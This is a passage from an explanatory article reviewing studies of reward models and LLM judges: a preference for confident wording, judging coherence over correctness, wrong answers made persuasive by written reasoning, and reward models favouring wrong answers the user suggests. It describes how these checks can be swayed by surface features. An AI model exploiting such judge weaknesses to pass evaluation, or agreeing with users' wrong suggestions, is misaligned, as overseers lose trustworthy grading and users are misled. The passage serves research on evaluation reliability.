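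This is the closest thing to a direct test of the order of learning, and it fits the shortcut explanation. But the loss can fall without the model ranking any more pairs correctly, because the model can widen the score gap on pairs it already gets right. The shortcut explanation also doesn't explain all the results. On questions with definite answers, such as college-level knowledge and programming, the larger models improved on more of the tests, while smaller ones improved little or not at all. More data apparently can't make up for knowledge or ability that the model lacks.

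### What remains when the shortcut is gone

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the preference for confident wording from trained reward models. They averaged the models' internal states for hedged answers and for direct answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They subtracted the component along that direction from each answer's internal state. The reward models then chose hedged correct answers more often.

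The reward models still scored direct wording higher on questions where they ranked the plain answers correctly, but they now scored hedged wording higher on questions where they ranked them incorrectly. So the models had some internal information about their own reliability, which the preference for confidence had been masking.

A related test supports this for some models but not all. The team added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each correct answer and checked whether the reward model preferred higher confidence on questions it could answer. For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the directions for confidence raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For two models based on Llama 3.1, fully removing them lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in one and from 0.27 to 0.10 in the other. In those two models, the directions apparently carried useful information about correctness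 as well as a preference for confidence.

### Checking coherence instead of truth

A solution can be internally consistent and still answer the wrong question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested mathematical reward models that estimate whether a solution is correct rather than whether people would like it, so raters' tastes are unlikely to explain the results. The team sampled 32 solutions to each question, changed part of the reward model's input, and measured how much its score changed.

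Deleting the question generally changed the scores least. Attaching the solution to a different question had a moderate effect, and replacing the numbers in the original question with random ones had a larger effect, especially on grade-school problems. Deleting everything except the final answer changed the scores most.

The reward models could also choose among solutions without the question. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters averaged 64.4% on four mathematics benchmarks. Using a reward model to pick one of 16 solutions raised this to 66.5% when the reward model was given the question and 66.1% when it wasn't. With the question but only the second half of each solution, the average was 65.5%.

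Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess coherence and don't need to understand the problem, but the evidence is mixed. Removing the question did little harm, but a written solution usually repeats the important numbers, so a reward model can often reconstruct the question from it. Selection had also added only about two points, so there was little gain to lose. Scores did change when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution, but a perfect judge's scores would change too, and this result shows that reward models do compare the question with the solution.

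More worryingly, swapping in an entirely different question had a smaller effect than changing the numbers, although a careful judge should reject the solution in both cases. This suggests that the reward models react more to a visible conflict between numbers than to a solution that doesn't address the question.

### When the judge sees the reasoning

A developer can show the judge a reasoning model's written reasoning along with its answer. The reasoning might contain useful evidence, or it might just make a wrong answer more persuasive. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions that people had typed into Google and got 23.2% of them right. Ten judges graded the answers, first without the reasoning and then with it.

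The table converts the published figures, which are shares of all answers, into shares of the wrong answers and of the right ones.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 86 | 16 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 58 | 74 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 11 | 17 |
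| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 9 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 9 | 44 |

The reasoning made wrong answers much more convincing to the weaker judges. For example, when a user asked about the girl in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns", Qwen3-8B first placed the song on the wrong album, then reasoned smoothly to the wrong name. After the first mistake, the text contained few signs of the error.

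Tu and colleagues describe the strong judges as more selective and say they sometimes make good use of the reasoning. Claude's overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% after it saw the reasoning, but most of the answers were wrong, so a stricter judge would gain accuracy without getting better at telling right from wrong. Claude also rejected 44% of the right answers, up from 9%. Its balanced score, the measure used in ProcessBench, fell from about 80% to 70%, and GPT-4o's fell slightly. Of these three strong judges, only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved, from about 69% to 76%.

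The reverse happened on grade-school mathematics, where 94% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it was given the reasoning, because it then accepted 99% of the answers. Greater leniency raises a judge's accuracy when most answers are right and lowers it when most are wrong, whether or not the judge evaluates the reasoning any better.

When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, all the judges, including the strong ones, accepted more answers after reading the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that its reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong.

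To find out what the judges were responding to, the team added four true statements unrelated to the question to the start of the reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. The final answer stayed the same. Another version used four false statements, such as that the orbit takes 100 days.

| Judge | Original reasoning | Four true but irrelevant statements | Four false and irrelevant statements |
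| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0 | 61.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 18.4 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The numbers are the percentages of answers each judge accepted, in a set where 44.8% were right. For all three judges, interrupting the text with true statements changed the acceptance rate more than making those statements false did. GPT-4o accepted slightly more answers when the statements were false. The same true statements had a smaller effect at the end of the reasoning, where they lowered GPT-4o's rate only to 39.2%.

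When a model changed the subject partway through an answer, such as from music to astronomy, DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected nearly every answer, including almost all of the right ones. A judge might reasonably distrust such a digression, but DeepSeek-V3.1's verdicts depended far more on how the text read than on whether the answer was true. All the judges in this study had to give a verdict without first working through the question, so judges that reason for themselves may do better.

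Reward models may also favour answers that fit the user's own words. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a wrong answer to the user's message as a suggestion. With the suggestion added, the five reward models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. They had ranked the right answer first without it, so inability to solve the questions can't be the reason. They may have preferred the wrong answer because it fit the conversation better, or because raters had rewarded agreement. Subtracting a single direction from the internal state had worked for hedging, but here it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with right ones.
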